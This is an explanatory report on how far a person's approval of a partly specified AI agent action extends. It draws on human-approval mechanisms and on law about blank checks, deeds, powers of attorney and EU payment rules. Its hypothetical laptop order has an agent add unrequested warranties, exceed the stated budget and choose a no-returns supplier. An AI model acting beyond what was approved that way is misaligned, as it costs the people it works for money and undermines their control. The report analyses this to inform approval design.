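# What Approving a Partially Specified AI Agent Action Should Authorize

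## Approvals that leave details open

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a person's goal by operating other software, for example to search a shop, send an email or pay an invoice. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues distinguish agents from older software by who chooses the steps. A spreadsheet or search engine carries out the operation its user specifies, while an agent is given a goal and chooses the steps itself. Because some of those steps cost money or are hard to reverse, developers often make the agent stop and ask first. An approval is a person's recorded agreement that the agent may carry out an action it has proposed.

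People often approve an action before every detail is settled. They approve a purchase with no supplier chosen, or a payment whose amount depends on next week's price, and the agent supplies the rest later. Usually nobody asks how much discretion the approval gave until the agent has picked something the person dislikes. People have long signed documents with blanks in them and sent human buyers out with loose instructions, but agents are about to make the problem much more common. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026, a person still had to approve each purchase. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, expects that safeguard to disappear, and thinks it should, because an agent that needs approval every time is only "a faster checkout button".

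### How an action pauses for approval

In software, an agent's action is a call to a function. The function has a name, such as "cancel order", and parameters, such as the order number, that need values before it can run. Under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to outside tools, every tool has a name and a schema that describes the parameters it expects. The model reads the person's request, picks a function and writes a call with the values filled in. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* explains that for functions a developer has defined, the model returns the call and the developer's code runs it. That code can wait for a person's approval before running the call.

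OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how an agent's run pauses for approval. The developer marks a function as needing approval. When the model calls that function, the software records an interruption instead of running it, and gives the application the pending call and a saved copy of the agent's state. The application asks a person to approve or reject the call, and the same run then resumes where it stopped. If the person takes a long time, the developer can store the saved state and resume later. The information shown to the person is fairly standard across the industry. In the confirmation feature that AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes, the application receives the function's name and parameter values and shows them to the person for approval or rejection.

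Approvals leave details open mostly because people give them early and at a high level. Open details would be rare if every approval came at the last moment, with every value on the screen. Buying laptops online, for example, takes a series of calls: one to search, one to create a basket, several to add items, and one to check out. A manager who approves a one-sentence plan at the start has seen none of these calls, and the values in the checkout call do not exist yet.

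The request itself can also leave out a detail because the person forgot to include it. In Anthropic's example, a user asks about the weather without naming a location, which the weather function requires. Claude Opus is much more likely to notice the omission and ask, while Claude Sonnet, a less capable model, might fill in New York. The person can see "New York" and object if the agent pauses for approval after guessing, but if they gave approval before the guess, nobody sees it until the result arrives.

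### Why some values are unknown

An agent could settle every detail before asking for approval. For a laptop order this is often feasible, since the agent can fill the basket, show it to the user and wait. But prices and stock can change before the user approves, and in 2026 they changed unusually fast for computer hardware. *Singapore PC prices surge as growing AI infrastructure competes for components* (Chee, 2026) reported that PC prices there had risen about 40 percent during the year, and some memory prices nearly 300 percent in twelve months. In *Lenovo Exec*, Andy Lin of Mark III Systems, a Houston company that resells and installs hardware, told the trade publication CRN that price quotes now last roughly a couple of weeks instead of a month or more, and that many customers cannot approve orders before the quotes expire. Another executive in the same article lost a deal because the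 product had sold out by the end of the day.

Ordinary office purchases have this problem too. According to Portland State University's staff notice *Dell*, Dell's quotes expire within 14 days, and its prices for standard configurations can now change at any time of year. In *Rising Memory Costs and Supply Delays*, UBC Okanagan asks departments to approve purchases quickly, because a lapsed quote has to be replaced, possibly at a higher price. So even an order with every value filled in may no longer be available by the time the approver reviews it. The agent must then either return to the approver with the new price or treat the old approval as covering a slightly different order from the one the person saw.

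The office manager also has other things to do, and can't answer a question about suppliers while in a meeting or on leave. One safe design is to let the request expire. *User authorized actions* (2025), guidance from Amazon's Cloudscape design system for software interfaces, recommends that an expired request leave a visible record and that the agent report that nothing ran. This prevents an unwanted purchase but leaves five people without computers on their first day, so a busy manager may prefer to approve the order with some details open and trust the agent to settle them.

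### Complete, open and standing approvals

An open detail is a parameter of the action, such as payee, amount or date, that has no fixed value when the person approves. Completion means setting that value later. These terms can be used to distinguish three kinds of approval that look much alike on a screen.

A complete approval leaves the agent nothing to choose. For example, Cloudscape's sample dialog for releasing new software lists the service, the version (2.1.0), the stage and the region, and includes a note that the operator has 24 hours to return to the old version. A person who approves it authorizes only that release.

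An open approval also covers a single action, but leaves some of its values blank. Rules for online payment already allow both kinds of approval. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases that agents make, lets the user approve either a finished checkout (a "closed mandate") or a set of constraints that the agent's eventual checkout must meet (an "open mandate").

Standing permission covers a whole class of actions, including ones not yet proposed. Cloudscape's dialogs for routine tools offer two versions, "Allow for this chat" and "Always allow", alongside the one-off "Allow this time". In payments, standing permission tends to take the form of a cap. Fortune (2026) described PayBox, a wallet for Claude and ChatGPT agents whose users can limit it to purchases under $100 or require a notice before each one. Visa and OpenAI are working on a similar arrangement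 in which users set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026).

An approval that leaves details open is easy to confuse with a standing permission, which nearly always leaves details open too but covers repeated actions. An approval to buy laptops ends when they arrive, so a bad choice by the agent affects only one order. A standing permission to buy equipment remains in force after the order, and the agent can repeat the same bad choice every month until somebody notices. AWS observes that standing permission moves human judgment from each action to the moment of the grant, and advises developers to tie every grant to a specific command, parameter shape or resource. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) points out another difficulty with fixing permission in advance. The access tokens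 that programs commonly use to carry a user's permission stay the same once issued, while an agent may come up with actions that nobody listed when granting them.

### The laptop order

Suppose an office manager approves an agent's proposal to "order laptops for the five new hires, about $6,000" and then turns to other work. The agent buys five laptops at $1,150 each, or $5,750 in total, from a supplier that doesn't accept returns. It also adds a $180 warranty to each laptop, which brings the total to $6,650.

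| Detail | Status at approval | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Type of goods | Fixed: laptops | Bought laptops |
| Quantity | Fixed: one for each of five new hires | Bought five |
| Total price | Fixed only roughly: "about $6,000" | Spent $6,650 |
| Model and unit price | Open | Chose a model at $1,150 |
| Supplier | Open | Chose one that takes no returns |
| Warranty | Never mentioned | Added five at $180 |
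| Right to return | Never mentioned | Bought without one |

The distinction between "open" and "never mentioned" details matters. A laptop order requires a model and a supplier, so a manager who leaves those out must expect somebody else to choose them. An order doesn't require a warranty, so the manager may have assumed there would be none or may not have thought about it. The lost right to return is an even stranger case, because the agent never entered it as a value and it came with the choice of supplier. If one of the five withdraws before starting, the company is left with a $1,150 laptop and a $180 warranty that it cannot return to the seller.

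The laptops alone came in $250 under the figure, and the warranties brought the total to $650 over it, or about 11 percent. But the manager could object to the warranties even without the overrun. If the agent had found laptops at $1,000 each, the total with the same warranties would have been $5,900, which is under the figure, and the manager could still have said that nobody asked for the warranties.

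### Principal and authority

Lawyers have terms for disputes of this kind, which they developed for human agents such as brokers, buyers and employees. The definitions below follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), which come from a summary of US agency law that courts often rely on.

A principal is the person or organization that an agent acts for and that keeps the right to control what the agent does. In the laptop order, the principal is the company, and the office manager speaks for it.

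Actual authority is the power an agent has because of what the principal said or did towards the agent, as reasonably understood when the agent acts. For the laptops, it would depend on what a buyer in the agent's place could reasonably have believed the company wanted when placing the order.

Apparent authority is the power that a principal's words or actions lead an outsider to believe an agent has, regardless of the agent's private instructions. If the company had told the supplier that the agent handles all its equipment orders, the supplier might be able to hold the company to the warranties even though the manager never wanted them.

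The law does not treat software as an agent in its own right. Agency rests on consent, and Desai and Riedl (2026) argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that software cannot enter a consensual relationship. This report therefore borrows these doctrines to frame the question.

### Three readings of the same approval

The manager's nine words will bear at least three readings, and each gives a different answer about the $6,650.

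On the narrowest reading, the approval covers only what the manager saw, which was five laptops for about $6,000. The agent must ask again about every value that was not on the screen. Taken strictly, this reading does not authorize a purchase, because the manager saw no supplier. It authorizes the agent to find one and return with a complete order. In its favor, ordinary confirmation dialogs work this way, with a yes covering only the values displayed. The drawback is delay, which may lose the order in a market where a quote lapses in two weeks and stock can sell out in an afternoon. Having to ask again also removes most of the point of approving early.

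On a middle reading, an approval authorizes whatever a reasonable agent would have understood it to authorize. Desai and Riedl give an example with a human assistant. At three in the afternoon, a boss hands over a document, says it must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to choose the most expensive option, given the urgency, the lack of direction and how commonly people use FedEx. The laptop order is harder. Choosing a supplier is plainly part of the job, as choosing a courier was. But the manager named a figure and did not say the order was urgent. The warranty is also an extra purchase, whereas FedEx was only a way of doing what the boss had asked. Experienced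 buyers might disagree about whether a warranty is normal for office machines or an upsell. The weakness of this reading is that neither the manager nor the agent can be certain beforehand what the approval covers.

The broadest reading lets the agent do anything the manager did not rule out. The manager said nothing against warranties or against suppliers that refuse returns, so both choices are authorized, and the only open question is whether $6,650 counts as "about $6,000". This reading is practical because a program can check an order against a list of prohibitions without guessing what anyone wants. But it requires the approver to think of every bad outcome in advance, which people are poor at. Wagman imagines a family that gives an agent a $5,000 budget to plan a holiday but doesn't think to set a rule about checked bags. They get a hotel forty minutes from the beach and flights that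 no longer include checked bags.

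## What a signature on an incomplete document authorizes

People have signed unfinished documents for centuries. A debtor signs a check and lets the creditor write in the amount, or a landowner signs a deed before finding a buyer. Disputes arise when the signer objects to what someone else filled in. The most detailed rules for these disputes concern negotiable instruments, which are checks, promissory notes and similar transferable documents that promise or order a payment. An outsider who buys such a document in good faith often has stronger rights than the person who filled it in. The rules between the signer and the person who filled it in are the closest to the case of an office manager and an AI agent.

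### Section 3-115 of the Uniform Commercial Code

The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) is a model statute on business dealings that American states enact as their own law. Clause (a) of its section 3-115, in the Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 3-115*, defines an incomplete instrument as a signed writing whose contents show, at the time of signing, that it is unfinished and that the signer meant someone to add words or numbers. A check with an empty amount line qualifies, because anyone can see what belongs there. A fully written note for $500 does not, even if the signer privately considered it a first draft.

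Clause (b) covers enforcement. Some gaps don't prevent it, because the law supplies the missing term. The official comment on the section, reprinted in PocketLaw's *Incomplete instrument*, gives common examples. A promissory note with no due date is payable on demand. A check with no payee is payable to bearer (whoever holds it). But the law supplies no amount for a check, so nobody can enforce a check with a blank amount until someone fills it in.

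The law may supply a value the parties did not want. In one of the comment's examples, a borrower and lender agree on a due date but don't write it on the note. The note is then payable on demand, but the borrower may have a defense if the lender demands payment before the agreed date.

Clause (c) covers unauthorized completion. Adding words or numbers without the signer's authority is an "alteration", and a separate section governs who bears the loss. Whether an addition is an alteration can depend entirely on facts outside the document. Suppose the lender writes June 1 in the space for the due date. If the parties had agreed on June 1, the note falls due that day. If they had agreed on September 1, the lender has altered the note, although it looks exactly the same. A reader can tell from the document whether there was a blank to fill, but has to look at the parties' dealings to learn what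 could go in it. The Nebraska Legislature cites First National Bank of McCook v. Hull, a 1973 case under an earlier version of the section, to show that when someone fills in a blank after the signer has handed the document over, the question is whether they had authority to do so.

Clause (d) puts the burden of proof on whoever denies that authority. Suppose a customer gives a plumber a signed check with no amount and tells him to write in no more than $300, but he writes $500. The customer has to prove the $300 limit. If the limit was only spoken, the customer may lose despite telling the truth. A text message stating the limit would avoid this problem. The rule thus puts the risk of poor records on the person who signed early, which seems fair for a check, since the signer could have written in the amount.

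### Section 20 of the Bills of Exchange Act

Section 20 of the Bills of Exchange Act 1882 sets out the British rule on "inchoate", or unfinished, instruments. A bill of exchange is a written order to pay money, such as a check. Subsection (1) covers a person who signs blank paper and hands it over to be made into a bill, and also a bill that lacks an important detail, such as the payee's name. Either way, the person with the paper has "prima facie authority" to fill it in, which a court presumes until someone disproves it. That person can supply a missing detail "in any way he thinks fit".

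On its own, that would match the broadest of the three readings of the laptop approval, but subsection (2) is far narrower. To enforce the bill against someone who signed before it was complete, the holder must have filled it in within a reasonable time and "strictly in accordance with the authority given".

The two subsections are compatible because they matter at different stages of a lawsuit. The holder can begin by producing the signed paper, without a letter of permission. The signer then has to show what the holder was permitted to write. If the signer shows this, the holder must have kept to it exactly, so £101 is not close enough if the agreed maximum was £100. The broad authority therefore mostly helps holders whose signers can't prove what they said.

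Section 20 also has a time limit, which section 3-115 lacks. The limit is a reasonable time, with no set number of days, and a court decides what is reasonable as a question of fact in each case.

### The stamp as a cap

The Act originally limited the holder's presumed authority. In the original wording, in the Irish Statute Book's *Bills of Exchange Act, 1882*, the signature had to be on stamped paper, and the holder could complete the bill for "any amount the stamp will cover". The government taxed bills through the stamp, and larger bills needed more expensive stamps. A person who signed paper stamped for bills of up to £100 therefore gave presumed authority for at most £100, whatever they had told, or forgotten to tell, the person who took it.

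The stamp had advantages over a spoken instruction. The signer set the maximum by choosing the paper before signing, and the person who filled in the bill could not misremember it. A stranger later offered the bill could check the figure against the stamp without knowing about the conversation behind it.

The limit set by the stamp was also crude. It rose in steps that followed the tax schedule, so a signer who had agreed to £60 might find £100 written above the signature if the same stamp covered both amounts. It limited only the amount and gave no protection against the wrong payee or the wrong date.

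India's version of section 20, set out in devgan.in's *NIA Section 20*, keeps the cap and also has a second limit, which is not visible on the document. Chagla (1952) explained in *Tarachand Kevalram vs Sikri Brothers* that a good-faith third party can recover more than the signer meant to pay, but anyone else is held to the intended amount, even if the stamp would cover more. In the United Kingdom, finance legislation ended the cap in 1970 by removing the references to stamps, and a holder's presumed authority there now extends to "any amount".

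Unlike a stamp, the manager's "about $6,000" was in a message that the supplier never saw, and it did not stop the agent from placing an order for $6,650. A payment card that declined any charge above $6,000 would have been much closer to a stamp.

### Handed over or put away

Someone who signs a form with a blank in it may be ready for it to be used, or may still be deciding. Section 20 presumes authority to complete a signed blank paper only if the signer delivered it "in order that it may be converted into a bill".

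In Baxendale v Bennett (1878), Bennett wanted to help a friend raise money, so he signed a bill as its acceptor, promising to pay it, and left the issuer's name blank. The friend did not need the bill and returned it. Bennett put it in an unlocked drawer, and somebody stole it, wrote in a name and put it into circulation. The Court of Appeal held that Bennett owed nothing, even to a plaintiff who had given value for the bill in good faith, because he had not authorized anyone to complete it, though he may have been careless in leaving it there. A court in Ceylon followed the case when a thief took a check from a man's drawer and filled it in. The man was not liable because he had not authorized anyone to put the check into circulation, according to the decision in LawNet, Sri Lanka's collection of legal materials.

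Smith v Prosser (1907) is harder than a case of theft, because the signer handed over the documents himself. Before leaving South Africa for England, Prosser signed some blank promissory notes and left them with an agent, who was to keep them until Prosser sent instructions to issue them. The agent filled them in and sold them without waiting for those instructions. The Court of Appeal held that Prosser was not liable to the buyer, because he had given the agent the notes only to look after and had not yet decided to issue them.

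In the North Carolina case *Lillie Phillips et al. v. J. B. Hensley et al* (1917), a person signed a note with the amount blank and gave it to a bank cashier for use, and the cashier wrote in a larger sum than the signer intended. Handing the note over for use gave the cashier implied authority to fill in an amount, and an innocent buyer could hold the signer to that amount. Prosser's agent also had a signed form with a blank in it, but the cases differed in what the signer had said should happen next.

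A signer may also keep an incomplete document without delivering it. When G. W. Lee died in Chicago, his papers included a deed to a city lot, signed and acknowledged, with the new owner's name left blank. B. T. Lee then filled in the name of Lois Cogswell and delivered the deed, without authority to do either. G. W. Lee's heirs won a judgment to recover the land from the people who had since acquired it, and the dispute continued to the U.S. Supreme Court.

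If the manager had written "get a laptop order ready and I'll tell you when to place it", the purchasing agent would have been in the same position as Prosser's agent. It could have filled a basket, but it would not have had permission to buy the goods, even though the manager had already given it the company's card details.

### Deeds signed in blank

A deed is a more formal document, which people use to transfer land and sometimes shares. Traditionally its maker sealed it and then delivered it, which meant doing something to show that they accepted it as binding. English courts would not let someone complete a deed on spoken or implied permission. In Hibblewhite v M'Morine (1840), the seller of some railway shares had executed the transfer without the buyer's name in it, and the court held that it was not a valid deed. A person who makes a deed for someone else needs authority that is itself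 given by deed. The judges also worried that if people could fill in the name later, sealed documents would pass from hand to hand like bills of exchange.

Powell v London and Provincial Bank (1893) applied the rule to a borrower who gave a bank a sealed but blank transfer of stock as security. The bank later filled in the details and registered the stock. The court held that the borrower had never delivered the completed document as his deed, so the bank did not get legal title.

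*Secretarial practice*, a manual for company secretaries, explains what this meant for buyers of shares. If the company's rules required a deed, the seller had to insert the buyer's name before executing it. Otherwise, the buyer could not make the company put him on its register, though he still had an equitable title, a claim to the shares that came from the contract of sale rather than the deed. If the rules did not require a deed, the buyer could fill in his name and ask the company to register him.

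New Zealand went further and made it an offence to sign a share transfer that did not have the buyer's name on it in ink. The fine was between £20 and £100, and the transfer was void. When a Dr Wanless was prosecuted in 1888, a newspaper in the Papers Past archive agreed with the verdict but complained that the practice was almost a custom and that ending it would be very inconvenient.

### The reused signature pages

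The strict approach to deeds caused trouble again in 2003, when a Leeds firm called Mercury ran a tax scheme for about 23 clients. Each client had to sign three deeds. They signed drafts in November, and when the final versions were ready, someone detached the signature pages and stapled them to the new documents. The tax authority suspected fraud and obtained search warrants, which Mercury challenged before a High Court judge. Underhill (2008), in *Mercury Tax Group Ltd & Anor, R (on the application of)*, rejected the firm's argument that the swap did not affect the deeds' validity.

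Some of the changes between the drafts and the final versions filled in visible blanks, including the names of the trustee company and the purchaser. Others altered parts of the drafts that had not been left blank. The scheme depended on buying and selling a government security. The drafts named one that matured in November 2003, but the final versions named one that matured in June 2004, apparently because the work was running late. The sum placed in trust went from £2,510 to £3,000, and the trust deed shrank from 43 clauses to 35.

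Mercury's barrister argued that people who sign a document with blanks must expect someone to fill them in, and that the result binds them if they could reasonably have expected it. This is close to the middle reading of the laptop approval. He accepted that his argument did not cover the changes made where there was no blank. For the change of security, he relied on a bank letter that mentioned the June 2004 security and that one client, Alain Grisay, had signed on 25 November.

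The judge, Underhill, was not sure that this amounted to permission. The letter did not mention that the security had changed, or that the change would mean altering documents Grisay had already signed. Not every client might have noticed and understood this. Underhill accepted that the clients probably had no commercial reason to care which security the scheme used, but signing contracts about one security did not commit them to the same contracts about another.

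The stapling itself was also a problem. Koenigsblatt v Sweet (1923) had allowed authorized changes to a document that a person had signed, but Underhill knew of no case that allowed someone to take a signature from one document and use it on another. People expect the document to exist when they sign it, and he thought this gave them some protection against fraud and mistakes. For deeds, a 1989 statute also requires the signature and the witness's attestation to be part of the same physical document. According to Mondaq's *execution of documents at a virtual signing or closing*, two professional bodies for English solicitors then wrote guidance on signing documents remotely.

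### The softer American rule for deeds

American courts were more tolerant of blanks in deeds, although the people who relied on such deeds lost both of the leading U.S. Supreme Court cases. In *Drury v. Foster* (1864), Foster wanted money for a business venture and asked his wife to mortgage her land. A notary drew up the mortgage without the lender's name or the amount and took it to her. She told the notary that she was afraid the venture would fail, but that her husband wanted a few hundred dollars and she did not like to refuse. She signed it. Her husband then found a lender, Drury, who knew nothing of this, and filled in the mortgage for $12,800.

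The court stated a broad general rule. If a person who is free to convey land signs a deed in blank and gives it to an agent with express or implied authority to complete it, the deed is good, and the authority can be oral. But Mrs. Foster was not bound, because under the law of the time a married woman could not appoint someone to make a deed for her. That ground is outdated, but the court's other ground is more interesting. Minnesota required an official to examine a wife apart from her husband and to record that she acknowledged the deed. The notary had done so and certified that he had explained its contents. The court held that she could not acknowledge the deed until the blanks were filled, because until then there was no deed. However carefully the notary interviewed her, he could not have told her about the $12,800, because nobody had written it in yet.

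Twenty years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allen v. Withrow* (1884) set two conditions for a deed signed in blank. The person authorized to fill in the blank must be the one who does so, and must do it before or when the deed is delivered to the new owner. According to the claimants to a share in a land company, the share's owner, John Tracey, had signed a deed without naming a recipient and given it to a Mr. Allen, who could insert his wife's name or anyone else's. Allen gave his wife the deed without filling in the blank, and it was still blank when she died. The court doubted this account but held that even if it were true, the deed would have transferred nothing.

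The U.S. Supreme Court took the same relaxed view of bonds in *Butler v. United States* (1875). Butler signed a printed form with blanks and gave it to Emory, a tax collector, to complete as a bond guaranteeing Emory's own good service. The court held Butler to the completed bond.

### Four questions for an open approval

In these cases, what the signature authorizes depends on whether the gap was visible, whether the signer meant someone to fill it, who could fill it, and by when. The same questions help with the laptop order.

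The approval had no printed blanks, but any reader could see that it left out the model and supplier. It had no visible gap for a warranty, so adding five of them resembles the new security in the Mercury deeds more than the name of the trustee company. The approval did give a price, and how far the actual price could differ from it depends on how "about" is interpreted.

Outsiders can also take warning from visible gaps. *Secretarial practice* explains that if a lender holds shares as security with a blank transfer and sells them with the transfer still blank, the buyer is on notice and gets no better right to them than the lender had. If the lender fills in the transfer first, an innocent buyer can get full title. The laptop supplier was like the innocent buyer in one respect, because it received a finished order and could not tell which parts the manager had seen.

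The manager did mean the agent to fill the gaps in the order, which was an instruction to buy, meant to be acted on immediately. The case would be different if the agent had found the same sentence in an unsent draft or in planning meeting notes.

The British rule presumes that whoever has the paper may fill the gap, while Allen v. Withrow requires the particular person the signer authorized. The stricter rule suits software approvals better, because an agent may pass part of a task to another program, and a manager who trusted one agent to pick a supplier has not obviously trusted the next one. Authority to fill a gap can also be very narrow. In Tarachand Kevalram, a broker, Hariram, took Rs 5,000 from a lender and later brought him a blank bill that a firm had signed. The lender completed the bill in his own favor, but Hariram had kept the money. The lender's counsel argued that anyone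 the signer gives a blank bill to is also the signer's agent for receiving the loan. Chagla refused to add that to the statute. The authority was "to complete the document and nothing more", and the firm, which had received nothing from the lender, did not have to pay. By the same reasoning, an agent that can choose a laptop supplier does not have permission to open a credit account with it.

Timing is easy to neglect because an approval on a screen has no obvious age. The manager approved the order for five people who were about to start work. If the agent had waited four months for a better price, two of them might have left and the rest would have found other computers. A court applying the British rule would probably consider four months unreasonable, but it would have to judge that from the circumstances. The manager could have avoided the question by including a deadline, such as "by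 Friday", in the approval.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A bill of exchange has very few blanks. Section 3 of the *Bills of Exchange Act 1882* (vLex) defines it as an unconditional written order from one person to another to pay a certain sum, on demand or at a fixed or determinable time, to a named person or to bearer. A document that orders anything besides a payment of money is not a bill, so a wrong completion can do little more than send money to the wrong person, in the wrong amount or on the wrong date. That is one reason the law can presume that the holder had authority.

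Even with so few blanks, people forget to say what should go in them. In *Russell v. Banknock Coal Co., Ltd* (1897), a case in the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, one party signed a blank acceptance as a favor and handed it to another without saying whether the recipient could name a third party as the person issuing the bill. A laptop order has a processor, a keyboard layout, a delivery address and a payment method, and perhaps a software subscription that renews every year. Someone who approves the order in one sentence probably hasn't thought about all of these.

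Putting the burden of proof on the approver is also harder to justify when an agent fills in the details. Checks would be of little use if creditors couldn't rely on them, but the office manager's approval is an internal message that no one accepted as payment. The agent's developer or operator may also have better records, including the steps by which the agent chose the supplier and added the warranties. It would be odd to make the manager prove a lack of authority from a nine-word message while the other side keeps the log. But the manager chose to approve early and could have asked to see the finished order. The UCC rule is easiest to justify where the approver kept a clear record of the instructions and could easily produce it.

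A bill also has a standard form that everybody knows, while the agent often writes the proposal that the person approves. The agent can leave out a line for warranties and then buy them. Software could make some gaps as visible as the empty line on a check by showing "supplier: not chosen" and "warranty: none" beside the total. The manager could then decide which of them to leave to the agent.

That would not help with the lost right to return the laptops, which was never a parameter. If an agent could settle only the gaps that the approver could see, it could not buy from anyone, because every seller has terms on returns, delivery and late payment that the approver has not read. The law of agency is a better guide to these details than the law of blank documents, because an agent can have actual authority without a list of blanks.

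## Deciding which details must be fixed before approval

An office manager can't read every term of a purchase before approving it, and doesn't need to. The manager can sort the details into three groups: those that need a value before approval, those the agent can settle within limits, and those the agent can settle freely. Lawmakers have already sorted details this way for people who manage a relative's money, merchants who agree on a sale before a price, and banks that handle online payments. They drew the lines in different places, partly because they were worried about different losses.

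### Powers that need an express grant

A power of attorney lets one person, the principal, authorize another, the agent, to act for them, often in case illness or age leaves the principal unable to manage their own affairs. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model statute for American states, lets the principal grant authority in very general words, such as authority to do everything the principal could do. The agent can then sell the principal's house, borrow against their belongings, dismiss their lawyer or liquidate their business.

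The same words do not let the agent make a gift. Section 201 of the Act, which took effect in September 2024 as the Utah Code's *Authority that requires specific grant*, lists powers that the document must grant expressly. They include making gifts, creating or revoking a trust, changing who inherits an account or an insurance payout, and delegating the agent's authority. The drafters thought these acts too dangerous to the principal's property and estate plan to be authorized by general language.

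The two groups differ in whether the principal gets something in return, as with a sale but not a gift. The size of the transaction can't explain the difference, since an agent could lose far more by selling a business badly than by giving a niece $100. A change of beneficiary has a further danger, because the money may not move until the principal has died and can no longer object.

The Act draws this line finely in its rules on insurance. Its 1988 predecessor let an agent with general authority over insurance name the beneficiary of a policy. Under the current Act, that agent can buy new policies for the principal's family and choose the type and amount of cover, which may involve a lot of money, but needs a specific grant to change who receives the payout.

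Similarly, an agent with general authority can hire an accountant or an investment manager, but can't delegate their own authority without an express grant. For an AI agent, the equivalent distinction might be between consulting a price-comparison service and handing the whole purchase to another agent.

Even with an express grant, an agent who is not the principal's ancestor, spouse or descendant can't use any of these powers to benefit themselves or someone they have a legal duty to support, unless the document says otherwise. For example, a neighbor with express power to make gifts can't make one to themselves. A power to make gifts also comes with default limits on the amount each recipient can get, which the principal can raise or lower. The agent can choose the amount within those limits.

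### Terms that a sale can leave open

Sales law is much less strict. Section 2-204 of the Uniform Commercial Code, in the New York State Senate's *Formation in General*, allows a contract for goods to leave one or more terms open, as long as the parties intended to make a contract and a court has a reasonably certain basis for a remedy if one of them breaks it.

The price itself can be missing. Under section 2-305, in the New York State Senate's *Open Price Term*, the price is whatever is reasonable at the time of delivery if the parties say nothing about it, plan to agree on it later but fail, or rely on a market price that is never published. They can also let one side set the price, which that side must do in good faith. For smaller matters, section 2-311, in the New York State Senate's *Options and Cooperation Respecting Performance*, lets the buyer choose the assortment of goods and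 the seller generally arrange the shipping, unless the parties agree otherwise.

Courts can fill these gaps because they can refer to the going price of a laptop and the usual ways merchants ship one. None of the three sections supplies a quantity, and it's hard to see how one could, because there is no standard number of laptops for an office to buy and only the buyer knows how many people need one.

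If the parties meant not to be bound until they had fixed the price, and they never fix it, there is no contract, even if a market price is available. The buyer returns the goods, or pays their reasonable value if that is impossible, and the seller returns any money already paid. The official comment, which the Hawaii State Legislature publishes, contrasts a cotton grader, whom another grader could probably replace, with a known and trusted expert who is to value a painting that has no market price. If the painting expert becomes unavailable, a court may well find that the parties never meant to deal on anyone else's valuation. An approval can also depend on a particular person. If the manager agreed to the laptops because the head of IT was going to choose the model, the approval doesn't cover a model the agent chooses, even a good one.

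The number of missing details matters too. According to the comment to section 2-204 on the D.C. Council's website, the more terms the parties leave open, the less likely they are to have intended a binding deal, although their conduct may show that they did. Similarly, someone who approves "new equipment for the team" with no quantity, budget or date has probably asked for a proposal.

These rules determine only whether a buyer and a seller have a contract, which is a narrower question than the manager's. The buyer's own company may never have authorized the contract, even if the price is reasonable. But the rules do provide a useful test for an open detail: whether anyone could later compare the agent's choice with an outside standard.

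### Payments tied to an amount and a payee

European payment law fixes the two details a sale can most easily leave for later. For many online payments, a bank must apply strong customer authentication, which checks at least two of three things: something the payer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The check produces a code that the bank accepts only once.

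Article 5 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* adds a requirement called dynamic linking. The bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. Any change to either invalidates the code. A manager who authenticates a payment of €5,750 to one shop has not approved €5,751 to the same shop, or €5,750 to a different one.

Nothing else about the order affects the code. The shop could send laptops with the wrong keyboards, or include five warranties in the €5,750, and the code would still match. Even the payee may mean little to the person approving. The European Banking Authority has pointed out that the regulation does not specify how to identify the payee, so a bank may use the account number, which few managers would recognize.

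Article 5 also covers payments whose final amount is not yet known. When a hotel or car rental company blocks money on a card before the final bill is ready, the code is tied to the exact amount the payer agreed to have blocked. When a payer approves a batch of payments, the code is tied to the total and the listed payees, but not to each payee's share. In both cases the payer fixes an overall amount but leaves the final bill or the individual shares open.

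The regulation also lets banks skip strong authentication in several situations:

- **Small payments.** An online payment of up to €30 can go through if such payments since the last full check total no more than €100 or number no more than five.
- **Trusted payees.** The payer can put a payee on a list, with a full check, and pay them later without another one.
- **Repeat payments.** After a full check on the first payment, later ones of the same amount to the same payee can go through.
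- **The payer's own accounts.** A transfer between two accounts that the payer holds at the same bank does not need a check.

In each case, one of the usual worries is absent because the possible loss is small, the payer has already chosen the recipient, or nobody else receives the money. Businesses may also use dedicated payment systems without strong authentication if regulators are satisfied that the systems are equally secure.

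Payments by AI agents fall under the same rules. The law firm Osborne Clarke finds no special EU regime for them and expects more disputes about whether the user authorized the payee, the amount and the timing. One possible way around the rules is to treat an agent's purchase as a payment that the merchant initiated, like a subscription renewal. Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, argues that this would fail under the draft Payment Services Regulation, because a customer who tells an agent to buy something has triggered the payment. A customer could still give a standing mandate directly to the merchant. The draft is not yet law, because although the Council of the EU adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, the European Parliament has still to vote (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*).

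An approval to buy laptops from a supplier not yet chosen can't produce a valid code under Article 5, because there is no payee to link the code to. Unless an exemption applies, the agent has to come back for approval once it has found a supplier and a price. It can still use the earlier approval to determine what to look for.

### Five criteria for sorting the details

**Who receives the benefit.** Section 201 singles out gifts and changes of beneficiary, and Article 5 fixes the payee. An agent under a power of attorney can buy from any shop with only general authority, while Article 5 requires the payer to agree to the particular shop. This difference makes sense because Article 5 applies when the money is about to move and the payee is known, and it guards against fraud, where the payer may get nothing in return. Approval early in a purchase can therefore leave the supplier open within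 limits, but approval of a gift, refund or salary payment should fix the recipient.

**The possible loss** should be measured by the worst value the agent could plausibly choose, since the likely loss will nearly always look harmless. Small losses also add up, which is why the exemption for small payments limits their running total as well as the size of each payment.

Which details must be fixed before approval depends partly on whether anyone can undo the action. Sales law can allow a missing price partly because a court can order the goods and the money returned if there was no deal. An agent can't take back an email containing confidential prices. Some actions can be undone only for a limited time, such as a purchase from a shop that accepts returns for 14 days.

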